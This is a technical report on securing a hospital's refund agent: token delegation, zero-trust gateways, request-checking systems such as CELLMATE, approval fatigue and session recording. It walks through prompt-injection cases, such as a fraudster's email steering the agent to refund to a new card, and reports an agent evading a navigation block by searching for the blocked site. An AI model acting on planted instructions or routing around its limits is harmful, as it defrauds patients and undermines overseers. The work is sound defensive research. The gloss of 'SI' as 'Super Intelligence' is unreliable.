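An agent with full CDP access can read only the placeholder, which is useless outside that proxy. If a fraudulent email persuaded the agent to send its session cookie, the attacker would get nothing of value. The agent can still use the account through the proxy, so this prevents credential theft but doesn't stop the agent from issuing a bad refund.

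The substitution will be difficult with some applications. If a page's script reads the cookie, the placeholder may cause an error. Many newer applications keep a token in the browser's storage and use their own script to add it to requests. The proxy must then find and replace that token in both the console's responses and the browser's requests, and an update to the application could break this process. The hospital should test a complete refund, including a session renewal, before relying on the substitution.

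The proxy holds every agent's secrets, which also makes it an attractive target. A flaw like the one Ghosh fixed in Tracekit Box could send those secrets to the wrong site. A hospital can limit the damage by giving each proxy only the credentials for its task and tying each credential to one destination.

Having a password manager or a clerk enter the password is simpler but weaker, because the real cookie still ends up in the browser. The agent should also have no way to ask the clerk for a password in chat. NIST points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets agents request information from people and warns against using this to request sensitive information. A rule that clerks never type secrets into the agent's chat window would also protect those secrets if a hostile email got the agent to ask for them.

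### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST asked the public about many of these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The questions covered use cases, identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection. NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded. It also asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Limiting privileges is easier for refunds than for open-ended office work, since a refund follows much the same steps each time.

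The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that, in replies to a separate NIST request about agent security, companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare called for agents to have unique, verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. The respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity products and have an interest in that conclusion, although NIST also called for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials in its August post.

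The August post, which drew on those comments, argues that organisations deploying agents are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing logins and granting broad access, when they could already use short-lived tokens restricted to one application. NIST is less confident about consumers, whose agents a business does not control. Work on giving people's agents their own authenticators is at an early stage, and NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October with principles for building these systems.

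NIST developed its guidance on tokens separately and published a draft for federal agencies and cloud providers in December 2025 (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*). The consultancy KPMG advised clients not to wait for the final version before listing their signing keys, checking audience restrictions and reviewing how they validate tokens. Signing keys matter because anyone who steals one can forge a token for any clerk, agent and amount. NIST (2026) announced the final guidance on 15 September. It covers issuing, verifying and revoking tokens for single sign-on, logins shared between organisations and API access (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). KPMG expected separate guidance for AI agents to follow.

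The agent project is still taking comments. Its page on the site of NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the page's term for AI.) The centre eventually aims to produce a practice guide with examples built in its own laboratory. The US government needs such a guide too. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quoted the official Doug Cossa as saying that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

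### When one agent delegates to another

The NIST project starts with agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. Even inside one hospital, an agent may pass work to another, as when the refund agent asks a records agent to find both payments for a scan. The records agent needs permission to read one account, but not to issue refunds.

The refund agent's software can use token exchange again. It presents the clerk's delegated token and the records agent's identity, and requests a new token with only `account:read`. The new token nests the actors:

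```json
"sub": "clerk-417",
"act": {
  "sub": "records-agent-2",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent-7" }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the request, and the inner actor is the agent that delegated to it. RFC 8693 treats the inner actor as history only. The gateway must base its decision on the current actor and the token's top-level claims, so the records agent cannot gain refund rights just because the refund agent appears in its token.

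The Coalition for Secure AI sets three conditions for such chains. Permissions should narrow at each step and must never exceed those of whoever delegated them. The organisation should set a maximum chain length. If the clerk cancels the task, every later delegation should end too. The last condition is the hardest to meet with signed tokens, because a gateway that checks only the signature and expiry will accept the records agent's token until it expires. Short token lifetimes limit that delay. When a chain includes another company's agent, the hospital can limit the permissions it delegates and how long they last, but cannot control what happens further along the chain.

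*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that OAuth and similar protocols remain useful for a single agent but fall well short for systems of many interacting agents. The criticism has some force, because the chain exists only if each agent's software performs the exchange. If the refund agent sends the records agent a written request, and the records agent acts under its own account, the clerk's name and limits are lost. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry the original context through a series of calls like this.

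Even when each agent's token is narrowly scoped, two agents together can do something neither is permitted to do alone. Suppose the records agent can read patient ledgers but not send email, and a correspondence agent can send email but not open ledgers. If the records agent passes a ledger to the correspondence agent as ordinary text, the correspondence agent can email it to an outsider. Each token is valid and each request looks legitimate on its own, so to stop the email, the gateway would need to know where its contents came from.

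## Access decisions on each request

The gateway in front of the billing console may be unable to track data as it moves between agents, but it can check every request it receives. The quality of that check depends on the information the gateway has about the agent and the request's effect.

### How a zero-trust decision works

The usual reference for zero trust is NIST SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It splits the policy decision point into two parts. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs its decision. The policy administrator carries out that decision by creating any credential the session needs and signaling the policy enforcement point to open or close the connection.

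The engine draws on the request itself, records of users and devices, the application's own requirements, and reports of current attacks. It can require every condition to hold, or it can combine the evidence into a weighted score. Requiring every condition is safer for refunds, because with a score, a good result on the browser check could offset a wrong card number. The engine can also judge a request alone or against recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An engine that judged each request alone would miss this change, because each request looks normal.

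The $180 refund would pass through these parts as follows:

1. The enforcement point holds the POST request that the agent's click produced.
2. The enforcement point sends the policy engine the request's address and fields, the agent's token and the identity of the browser's machine.
3. The engine looks up the clerk, the agent, the open refund request and the original payment.
4. The engine applies the hospital's policy and logs the result.
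5. The administrator tells the enforcement point to release the request. After a denial, it could also end the session.
6. The console receives the request and issues the refund.

The zero-trust system does not check the request again after step 5. Rose and colleagues call the area behind the enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has already passed security. The hospital should keep this zone small by placing the gateway directly in front of the console.

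SP 800-207 is ambiguous about how often to make access decisions. Its definition of zero trust calls for a decision on each request, but one of its basic tenets allows access to be granted for each session, based on a check made "sometime recently". A session-level check might be enough for a clerk reading a staff handbook, but it is not enough for an agent that can read a fraudulent email halfway through a session and then act on it.

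NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products, so a hospital can buy many of these parts. The hospital still has to choose signals that make sense for an agent.

### Signals that fit an agent

Many access systems use signals that assume a person at a keyboard. Some still work for an agent, but with a different meaning.

| Signal | What it means for an agent | What to check |
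|---|---|---|
| Device health | Still useful, but the device is a disposable machine | Signed proof that it started from the approved browser image |
| Location | Usually the same data centre | Whether the request came from this agent's machine |
| Working hours | Little, since the agent can work all night | Whether the task is open and the clerk still has the right to delegate it |
| Multi-factor login | Shows that a clerk signed in, perhaps hours ago | The software's own key, and a fresh login by the clerk for large refunds |
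| Typing behaviour | Almost nothing, since software generates the keystrokes | The rate and order of actions |

If an agent's credentials are used from anywhere except its assigned machine, someone has probably stolen them. Limits on the action rate should depend on the task, because an agent may legitimately work faster than a clerk. For example, one refund might need ten page views, so a hundred would justify stopping the session.

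The engine can also base its decision on what the agent has already read. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests marking an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data, and blocking its access to external services until someone clears the mark. In the refund case, the gateway could block outgoing email after the agent opens a patient's ledger. This would also stop the agent from sending a harmless confirmation, but the billing console could send a standard one instead. Banning refunds after the agent reads outside content would block all of them, because every refund starts with a patient's email.

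An agent acting on a fraudulent email can still pass all these checks, so the gateway can stop the bad refund only by evaluating the content of the request.

### From a click to its effect

By the time the agent's click reaches the gateway, it might look like this:

```
POST /accounts/5521/refunds
payment=88213&amount=400000&card=7714
```

To recognize this request as a 4,000-dollar refund, the gateway has to know that the address issues refunds and that the console counts in cents. Some requests contain even less information. A console might save the amount on one page and send only `confirm=yes` from the next, so the gateway would have to store the earlier request or query the billing system.

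Rules on an agent's browser commands can be easy to get around. Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent off Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to it, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

*AC4A* (2026) controls what the agent can see on the page. In its game website example, an agent with read permission could see the game history, but dark boxes covered the delete buttons. This could keep an agent from pressing the wrong button by mistake. But covering a button does not disable the request behind it, so the billing console would still need a check on requests.

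### CELLMATE

Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE to translate web requests into actions that a policy can describe. A website's developer, or a trusted third party, first writes an *agent sitemap* that names each type of request. Amazon's sitemap might label a POST request to a checkout address as `PlaceOrder`. An entry can also specify where an important value appears, such as the part of the checkout page that shows the total. The researchers wrote a sitemap of 51 GitLab operations by hand, using the site's own list of addresses and functions.

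Developers or administrators also write a library of small policies. Each one allows an action, denies it or sets a condition, such as a maximum order value. When a user gives the agent a task, a language model predicts which sites the task needs. It then picks the smallest sufficient set of policies for each site and fills in any values. The model receives only the task and the policy library, so text on a web page cannot influence the choice. The user reviews the selection, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

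A Chrome extension then intercepts every HTTP request from the agent's session and looks up the matching action. If a condition depends on a value shown on the page, the extension tracks and stores that value, because the page may disappear before the browser sends the order request. CELLMATE also slows rapid actions so that the agent can't place an order before the displayed total updates. Optional counters prevent an agent with a $50 limit from checking out two $49 carts.

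In a benchmark of 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, three models chose exactly the right policies 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and category. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. A billing office can avoid such mistakes by having an administrator write one fixed policy for refunds.

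Meng and colleagues tested enforcement by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They set permissions for two harmless GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it, then ran 12 scripts that attempted attacks from the WASP benchmark, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's login key. CELLMATE blocked all 12. This is strong evidence that the enforcement works, because the result does not depend on a model resisting the attack. But every attack needed an action outside the permissions, and the test did not measure how often CELLMATE would interfere with ordinary work.

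CELLMATE added little delay. Eleven page navigations took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). The extension used about 25 megabytes of memory.

CELLMATE has four main limits:

- It cannot stop misuse of a permitted action. An agent that may post comments can post a harmful one.
- It does not inspect WebSockets, which are connections that some sites keep open for live updates.
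- If the sitemap omits an action, the user has only the protection that existed before.
- It assumes that the agent cannot change browser settings or use developer tools.

The last assumption is a problem for agents that control Chromium over CDP, since software with full CDP access could probably interfere with the extension. A gateway outside the browser avoids this risk but cannot read values from the page, so it would need to get them from the billing system.

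### Later tests of request checking

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) used a modified CELLMATE proxy in their system, COBRA, and tested it on WASP with CELLMATE's sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit. When the proxy could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded, all through operations on a permitted site. With the sitemaps, none succeeded and the legitimate tasks still worked. Two further attacks depended on the wording of a permitted comment, which the proxy could not evaluate.

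COBRA also writes its plan before the agent reads any page, and limits the values allowed at each step. In 26 tests, attackers kept the authorised action and destination but changed a value in the request, as a fraudster might change the card on a refund. All 26 attacks succeeded without the limits on values, and none succeeded with them. However, COBRA completed none of the 11 harmless tasks in which users told it to take a missing value from a record on file, though it stopped safely each time. A refund depends on this kind of record, so the gateway itself should look up the original card in the billing system.

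These results support CELLMATE's approach, but Ilia Shumailov worked on both projects and both used the same benchmark. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) left CELLMATE out of a comparison because the published version had no policies for the test sites. There still seems to be no independent test.

The need for sitemaps is also a practical obstacle. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that drafts them. Its drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 website tasks, so a person would still have to check and complete them.

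If the application's developer is willing to help, the application can make the check itself. Hossen tested this on a purpose-built site, deciding before the agent started which access requests the user's task authorised. In all 70 attack runs, the agent followed the planted instructions and the site rejected the resulting request. The site accepted the authorised request in all 73 control runs. When Hossen only told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text could not authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

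### A policy for the refund agent

A short policy for the billing console could look like this. The first decision it reaches is final.

```
decide(request, token, machine):
    if token is invalid, expired or revoked:      DENY
    if machine.browser_image is not approved:     DENY

    task   = open_requests[token.request]
    action = sitemap.match(request)

    if action is EXPORT:                          DENY
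    if request.account != task.account:           DENY
    if action is VIEW_BILLING:                    ALLOW

    if action is ISSUE_REFUND:
        payment = billing_system.find(request.payment)
        if payment.account != task.account:       DENY
        if request.card != payment.card:          DENY
        if request.amount > payment.refundable:   DENY
        if task.refund_sent:                      DENY
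        if request.amount > token.max_amount:     ASK A CLERK
        ALLOW

    DENY
```

A real policy would also have to allow sign-in and the console's scripts and images. `payment.refundable` is the original payment minus any earlier refunds, and `token.max_amount` is $500. The `refund_sent` check stops the agent from splitting a $4,000 refund into eight refunds of $500. The engine has to set `refund_sent` in the same step that releases the refund, or two simultaneous requests could both pass.

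Suppose a request comes in to refund $4,000 to a patient who paid twice for a hospital stay. The account, payment and card all match, but the amount is over $500, so the gateway holds the request and refers it to a clerk.

If an agent requests a $180 refund to a new card given in a fraudster's email, the gateway denies the request because the card does not match the payment record. The agent's assessment of the email does not affect this decision.

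A patient has two scans on the same day and pays for both, then writes that the second payment was a mistake. The agent agrees, and the gateway allows the refund because every check passes. The hospital loses the $180 it was owed for the second scan.

The policy permits the third request, but the request is wrong. To catch it, the policy would need to check the radiology system for a second scan. That check is worth adding if such claims are common, but the hospital can't anticipate every false one.

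The policy may also contain mistakes. Rashidi found that the enforcement systems in the survey all assumed an honest policy author and did not address errors in the rules. When Zingrillo and colleagues had a model write the limits for 30 test cases, 28 sets were correct, one blocked an authorised operation and one allowed an unauthorised operation. The hospital should therefore test the policy on examples it expects to pass and examples it expects to fail, including amounts just above and below $500.

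### Checking again and revoking access

Rose and colleagues recommend checking access again after a set time, when the user requests a new resource or changes one, and when behaviour looks unusual. A gateway that checks access on every request does much of this automatically, if it uses current information. If it relies on permissions it stored in the morning, for example, it will still allow the clerk's requests after an administrator removes those permissions at noon.

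An agent can also keep a permission after it no longer needs it. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of its task that required it. Once the $180 refund has gone through, the agent may need to view the confirmation page, but it no longer needs permission to issue refunds.

A series of denials is another useful signal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another route after someone refuses permission. This can be harmless persistence or part of an attack, and the gateway may be unable to distinguish the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated checker that reviews a coding agent's actions. After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user for approval again. The refund gateway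 could similarly pause the session and alert a clerk.

When someone cancels a task, the identity service has to revoke the token, the gateway has to learn about it, and the enforcement point has to stop the next request. If these steps take *d* seconds and the agent sends *r* requests per second, up to

*N* = *r* × *d*

more requests can get through. An agent that sends one request every five seconds could make 60 during the full life of a five-minute token. If the gateway checks a list of revoked tokens every 15 seconds, the number falls to about three. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sending revocations to gateways as events, so that they can stop accepting a token almost immediately. The enforcement point should also close any open WebSockets, which can keep carrying messages without a new HTTP request.

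Revocation cannot reverse a refund that the console has already sent to the card processor, so the limit of one refund per task matters even when revocation is fast.

The hospital also needs a plan for when the policy engine fails. The Coalition for Secure AI says that gateways for highly capable agents must then block requests and switch to a safe alternative. Clerks can process urgent refund requests by hand until the engine is working again.

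### Human approval and fatigue

The $4,000 refund is safe only if the clerk examines it before approving it. People who see many approval prompts often stop examining them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the figure alone is not evidence of carelessness.

In a more worrying controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this study to support its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A clerk handling real money might be more careful, but the decline over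 a session should concern any office that relies on frequent approvals.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed individual actions approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Among the first 94 participants analysed, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval, although only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules. This is another reason to have an administrator write the refund policy.

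*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agent misuse. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of permission prompts. In 31, the permission prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Better information can help reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions. Each group of 20 saw a different type of prompt. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had attached a file containing raw invoice rows. The recipient and file name looked fine, so a reviewer needed to know how the agent had made the file.

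| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's original limits and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. Compared with the full history, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so they are weak evidence about a full working day.

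The hospital should therefore ask for approval rarely and make each prompt informative. If an office processes 200 refunds a day and ten exceed $500, requiring approval only above $500 would produce ten prompts. Chrome's approach of asking before every form submission would produce at least 200. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cautions that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. That finding is from a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, but it fits the refund case, because a clerk would never see the $180 refund for the second scan under the $500 threshold.

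For the $4,000 refund, the prompt should show both hospital payments and the refund details. The approval should apply only to that request, so any change to the amount or card triggers a new prompt. The gateway should take the details in the prompt from the request and the billing system, because a summary written by the agent could repeat a fraudster's story.

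## What a session recording captures

The gateway allowed the $180 refund for the second scan without asking a clerk. Suppose the radiology department points out three weeks later that the patient did have two scans. By then the isolation service has deleted the machine that ran the browser, so the hospital can work out what happened only from the records it kept.

### What each layer can establish

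A full record has up to nine layers. The browser or its host can supply the first six in this table, and the other three come from elsewhere.

| Layer | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video | What was on the screen? | Hidden text |
| DOM changes | What text and controls did the page contain? | Exactly how the page looked |
| Input actions | What did someone click or type? | Whether it was the agent or a clerk |
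| Console messages | Did the page's scripts report an error? | Anything the scripts did not log |
| CDP events | What did the agent's software command or read? | Why it did so |
| Network traffic | What did the browser send and receive? | What the page did with the reply |
| Gateway decisions | Whose authority was behind a request, and why did it pass? | What was on the page |
| Application's audit log | What did the billing console change? | What led to the change |
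| Agent transcript | What did the model receive, write and choose? | Whether the action took effect |

A log of Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) events may be the only browser record of what the agent read. If the agent's software retrieves the login cookies or the whole DOM, the CDP log would contain the command, but a video would show nothing unusual because the page's appearance doesn't change.

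Network traffic shows the refund's amount and card exactly as the browser sent them, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent reached that request. In *Enabling Reconstruction of Attacks on Users via Efficient Browsing Snapshots*, Vadrevu, Liu and colleagues (2017) note that even tools with full network traces sometimes cannot reconstruct every step a user took to reach an attack page. One reason is that clicks and requests on modern pages do not match up neatly.

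When a clerk takes over through live view, it becomes unclear whether the clerk or the agent performed a recorded input action. The hosting software should log each handover so that an investigator doesn't attribute the clerk's clicks to the agent.

### How rrweb records and rebuilds a page

Many session recorders store changes to the DOM instead of video. A common tool for this is rrweb, an open-source JavaScript library whose name stands for "record and replay the web". Potters (2025), in *What is rrweb?*, describes its event format. Recording and replay work like this:

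1. When recording starts, the script walks through the DOM and saves it as a tree in JSON. According to rrweb's package page, it also tries to copy stylesheets into this full snapshot and turns relative addresses into complete ones.
2. The script gives every node in the tree a number. The "Issue refund" button might be node 214.
3. The browser notifies the script when the page changes or someone clicks, types or scrolls. The script saves each change as a small event with a time and the numbers of the nodes involved.
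4. To replay the session, a player rebuilds the full snapshot inside a frame and keeps a map from the numbers to the new nodes.
5. The player applies each change after the same delay as in the original session.

The agent's click on the refund button could produce this event:

```json
{
  "type": 3,
  "timestamp": 1796119299000,
  "data": { "source": 2, "type": 2, "id": 214, "x": 640, "y": 412 }
}
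```

The outer type 3 means a change after the snapshot, source 2 means a mouse action, and the inner type 2 means a click. The timestamp is in milliseconds and corresponds to 10:01:39 UTC on 1 December 2026. If the console then displays "Refund issued", another event records that text as a new node.

*How does session replay work Part3*, by rrweb maintainer yz-yu, explains how an investigator can jump to a later moment in a recording. The player applies all the earlier changes at once, then continues at normal speed. This works only if the recording contains those earlier changes. If the recorder lost the event that added a payment table, the player could not apply later changes to the table's rows. An operator can limit the damage by having rrweb take a new full snapshot every few minutes.

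The player does not run the page's JavaScript. *How does session replay work Part4* explains that the player disables script elements and rebuilds the page in a sandboxed frame, where the browser also blocks pop-ups and form submissions. An investigator who replays the refund therefore can't accidentally send it again.

### What a DOM recording can miss

The visual accuracy of an rrweb recording depends on the page and the settings, although Potters calls it "perfect". The default options in rrweb's guide leave several gaps in the recording.

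By default, rrweb does not record what a script draws on a canvas, so a spreadsheet drawn that way may appear as an empty box. An operator can turn on canvas recording, but the player must then remove its sandbox to show the canvas, which the rrweb guide labels unsafe. An investigator replaying a hostile page should turn on canvas replay only on a disposable machine.

The recording script has to run inside a frame from another origin to capture it. Payment companies often supply card fields in their own frames, so the recording could lack the field that shows where a refund was going.

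rrweb hides only passwords by default, but a product built on it can hide much more. In Cloudflare's *Session recording*, the default is to mask every input field. If the agent types "180" into a refund form, the replay will not show the amount. The confirmation page may still display it as ordinary text, and the gateway log should contain it. Masking also protects patients' details, so turning it off could expose them in the recording.

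*How does Hotjar record your screen* (2024) points out that a page's HTML links to external images and stylesheets but does not contain them. By default, rrweb saves stylesheets but not images or fonts. During replay, the player must fetch each image from its original address, where the owner may have replaced or deleted it.

A replay can show something the agent never saw. The hospital's egress rules stop the agent's browser from loading images in patients' emails, but an office computer replaying the session may load them. A fraudster who controls one of these images could change it before the investigator looks, and would also learn that someone had opened the recording. The investigator should replay sessions with no outside network access.

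Some recorders also pause when nobody seems to be using the page. Grafana Labs' recorder pauses after a period without interaction and resumes when someone interacts again. An agent can read a page through CDP without moving the mouse, so its session may look idle while it is reading important text.

Network requests need a separate record as well, since rrweb still lists plugins for them on its roadmap.

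### Video and its storage cost

Video captures canvases, payment frames and images as they looked at the time, without having to rebuild anything. It takes far more space. At 2 megabits per second, eight hours of video needs

2,000,000 × 8 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 7,200,000,000 bytes,

or 7.2 gigabytes. Datadog, which sells a DOM-based recorder, expects it to send less than 100 kilobytes per minute. That comes to less than 48 megabytes in eight hours, or at least 150 times less than the video. Cloudflare warns that pages with live data or heavy animation produce many more events, but a billing console that mostly sits still should be cheap to record.

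DOM events are also easier to search than video. An investigator can search the stored text for an account number or find a sentence that was hidden on the page. The hidden sentence won't be visible in a video or a replay, so the investigator has to search the events directly.

Tools mentioned in rrweb's recipes convert its DOM recordings into video files, which have all the gaps of the original recordings. Anyone who relies on a video as evidence should therefore find out whether the recorder captured pixels or rebuilt the page later.

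For the refund agent, it would be reasonable to record DOM events throughout the session and save a screenshot before each refund. This adds little overhead, and an agent that works from screenshots already takes them.

### Recording in AgentCore Browser and Browser Run

Browser Run is Cloudflare's hosted browser for automated software, and its recording feature is in beta. Neither Browser Run nor Amazon's AgentCore Browser records a session unless the operator asks for it. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* and Cloudflare's documentation describe these differences:

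| | AgentCore Browser | Browser Run |
|---|---|---|
| How to turn recording on | Create a custom browser with recording enabled | Request it for each session |
| Browser data | DOM changes, user actions, console messages, CDP events, network events | DOM changes, mouse and keyboard events, page navigation |
| Where recordings go | The customer's own Amazon S3 storage | Cloudflare, which deletes them after 30 days |
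| Longest recording | No separate limit given | 2 hours |

AgentCore's replay page has a "video player", but AWS stores the recording as compressed JSON, so the player probably rebuilds the page from DOM changes. AWS does not list what that reconstruction leaves out. A hospital should record a test refund and check that every important value is readable in the replay.

Browser Run keeps a separate series of events for each tab. If the refund agent has the mailbox open in one tab and the billing console in another, the investigator gets two replays and has to line them up by time. Recordings are available for only 30 days. If a dispute comes up after three weeks, the investigator has only days to download the recording, and a quarterly audit could be too late.

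Neither recording includes the hospital gateway's decisions or the billing console's audit log. An older AWS page, *Live view and session replay (console)*, mentions agent information among the session details, but that is not a transcript of the model's inputs and outputs. The hospital has to collect the gateway decisions, the audit log and the model transcript itself.

### What a crash could lose

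One passage on AWS's page states that AgentCore uploads a recording when the session ends, but another describes uploads in chunks during the session and shows numbered batch files in a folder named after the session.

AgentCore uploads the recording in chunks, so a crash would lose only the events since the last completed upload. If it uploaded only at the end, a crash in the seventh hour could lose the whole recording. AWS does not give the upload interval, but if each chunk covered 30 seconds and the agent acted every five seconds, a crash would lose about six actions.

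The files are numbered, so the recording is more likely uploaded in chunks, and the other passage may refer only to the final batch. A hospital can find out by killing a test session halfway through and checking which files arrived.

Even a short gap in the recording could matter, because the last action before a crash might be a refund. Amplitude's *Rebuilding session replay’s delivery layer to be lighter on your page* explains that replay needs every event to reach the server in the right order, and that the way browsers close pages makes this difficult. The gateway and the billing console keep their logs on other machines, so the refund would still appear there, but the recording could be missing the click and the page around it.

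### Replaying a display or running the page again

If a row in the billing queue moves just as the agent clicks, a DOM replay shows the movement. To find out which script moved it, an investigator has to run the page's code again with the same inputs (re-execution). Researchers have built several browsers that record enough for this kind of investigation.

WebCapsule (2015) changed Chromium's rendering engine to save user input, network responses and values such as the current time. During replay, it fed them back to the page. Its developers recorded visits to 112 phishing pages, and 106 of the recordings replayed without navigation errors.

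ChromePic (2017), built by Vadrevu and colleagues, records the page at each user click and does not re-execute anything. It holds the click while it saves a screenshot, the DOM, the embedded images and the page's scripts. The page receives the click only after that, so a hostile page cannot change its appearance before the capture. In the main test, 22 people browsed for more than 16 hours and produced 5,949 captures. When the researchers tried a browser extension instead, a screenshot alone took a median of at least 140 milliseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds in ChromePic's modified browser.

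A ChromePic-style capture would suit an agent well because it shows the page at the moment of the click, while the transcript contains the page as the model saw it, perhaps several seconds earlier. If the two differ, the investigator can tell that the model chose the right row and the page then moved.

*WebRR* (Allen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) returned to re-execution and explained why WebCapsule's replays could go wrong. In one phishing attack, the page repeatedly contacted the same address, usually for a routine check and once for the attack itself. The number of checks differed during replay, so WebCapsule returned the wrong response and the attack never appeared, which could have led an investigator to conclude that nothing had happened.

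WebRR divides a page's JavaScript into separate units, such as one script or one response to a click. It replays them in the recorded order and supplies the recorded times, random values and network responses. It replayed seven attacks on Linux, Windows and Android. WebCapsule replayed only one of the four attacks that Allen and colleagues tried on it. The other three failed even after being rewritten for its outdated browser.

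| System | Measured slowdown | Storage for eight hours at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebCapsule | Less than 17% on input events (Linux) | 1.1 GB |
| ChromePic | Less than 120 milliseconds for 98% of captures (Linux) | Up to 0.5 GB |
| WebRR | 2.94% median and 3.44% average on page loading | 8.4 GB |

The tests used different sites and computers, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale. All three delays are short compared with a model call. WebRR uses more storage than the video example, although Allen and colleagues say their logs still contained a lot of debugging data.

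WebRR is a research prototype built on Chromium 83, a browser version from 2020, so it is a poor choice for opening emails from strangers today. Allen and colleagues examined ten popular sites that it struggled to replay, including Google, Amazon and Salesforce. The documentation for AgentCore and Browser Run describes the simpler kind of replay, which shows the display without running the page again.

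The WebRR study also found a weakness in recorders that run as scripts inside the page. In a tool modelled on an earlier system, Mugshot, a hostile page could destroy the log by overwriting a single object. rrweb normally runs in the page too, so a hostile page might interfere with it unless the hosting service keeps the recorder separate. WebRR runs inside the browser engine, where ordinary page scripts can't reach it. But if a page exploits a flaw to take over the browser, WebRR's record is reliable only up to that point.

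### Reconstructing the disputed refund

To investigate the $180 refund, the hospital needs to match entries from the browser recording, the gateway log, the billing console's audit log and the agent transcript, which it can do using three identifiers.

- **Session identifier:** the hosting service assigns `s-58` to the browser session, and the agent's software writes it in the transcript. The gateway logs it with every request from that browser.
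- **Request identifier:** the gateway assigns `q-311` to the refund request and returns it in a response header, which the browser's network record saves.
- **Delegation identifier:** the identity service puts `d-904` in the agent's token. It represents clerk 417's permission for this task and stays the same when the software renews the token.

An older billing console probably stores none of these, but its confirmation page shows a refund number, `RF-6620`, which the gateway can log next to `q-311`.

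The combined timeline for this invented case looks like this:

| Recorded time | Layer | Entry | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:03 | Gateway log | Accepts the first request from refund-agent-7, acting for clerk-417 | `s-58`, `d-904` |
| 10:00:41 | Browser recording | The mailbox displays the patient's email: "My second payment was a mistake" | `s-58` |
| 10:00:44 | Agent transcript | The model receives a capture containing that sentence | `s-58` |
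| 10:01:30 | Browser recording | The console displays two payments of $180 | `s-58` |
| 10:01:38 | Agent transcript | The model writes that the patient has confirmed a duplicate, and chooses "Issue refund" | `s-58` |
| 10:01:39 | Browser recording | The click lands on node 214, and the browser sends a POST request | `s-58`, `q-311` |
| 10:01:39 | Gateway log | The account, card and amount pass, so the gateway allows the request | `s-58`, `q-311`, `d-904`, `RF-6620` |
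| 10:01:36 | Billing audit log | The agent's account refunds $180 | `RF-6620` |

The billing console's clock is a few seconds slow, so sorting the entries by time alone would put the refund before the click that caused it. The refund number shows where the last entry belongs.

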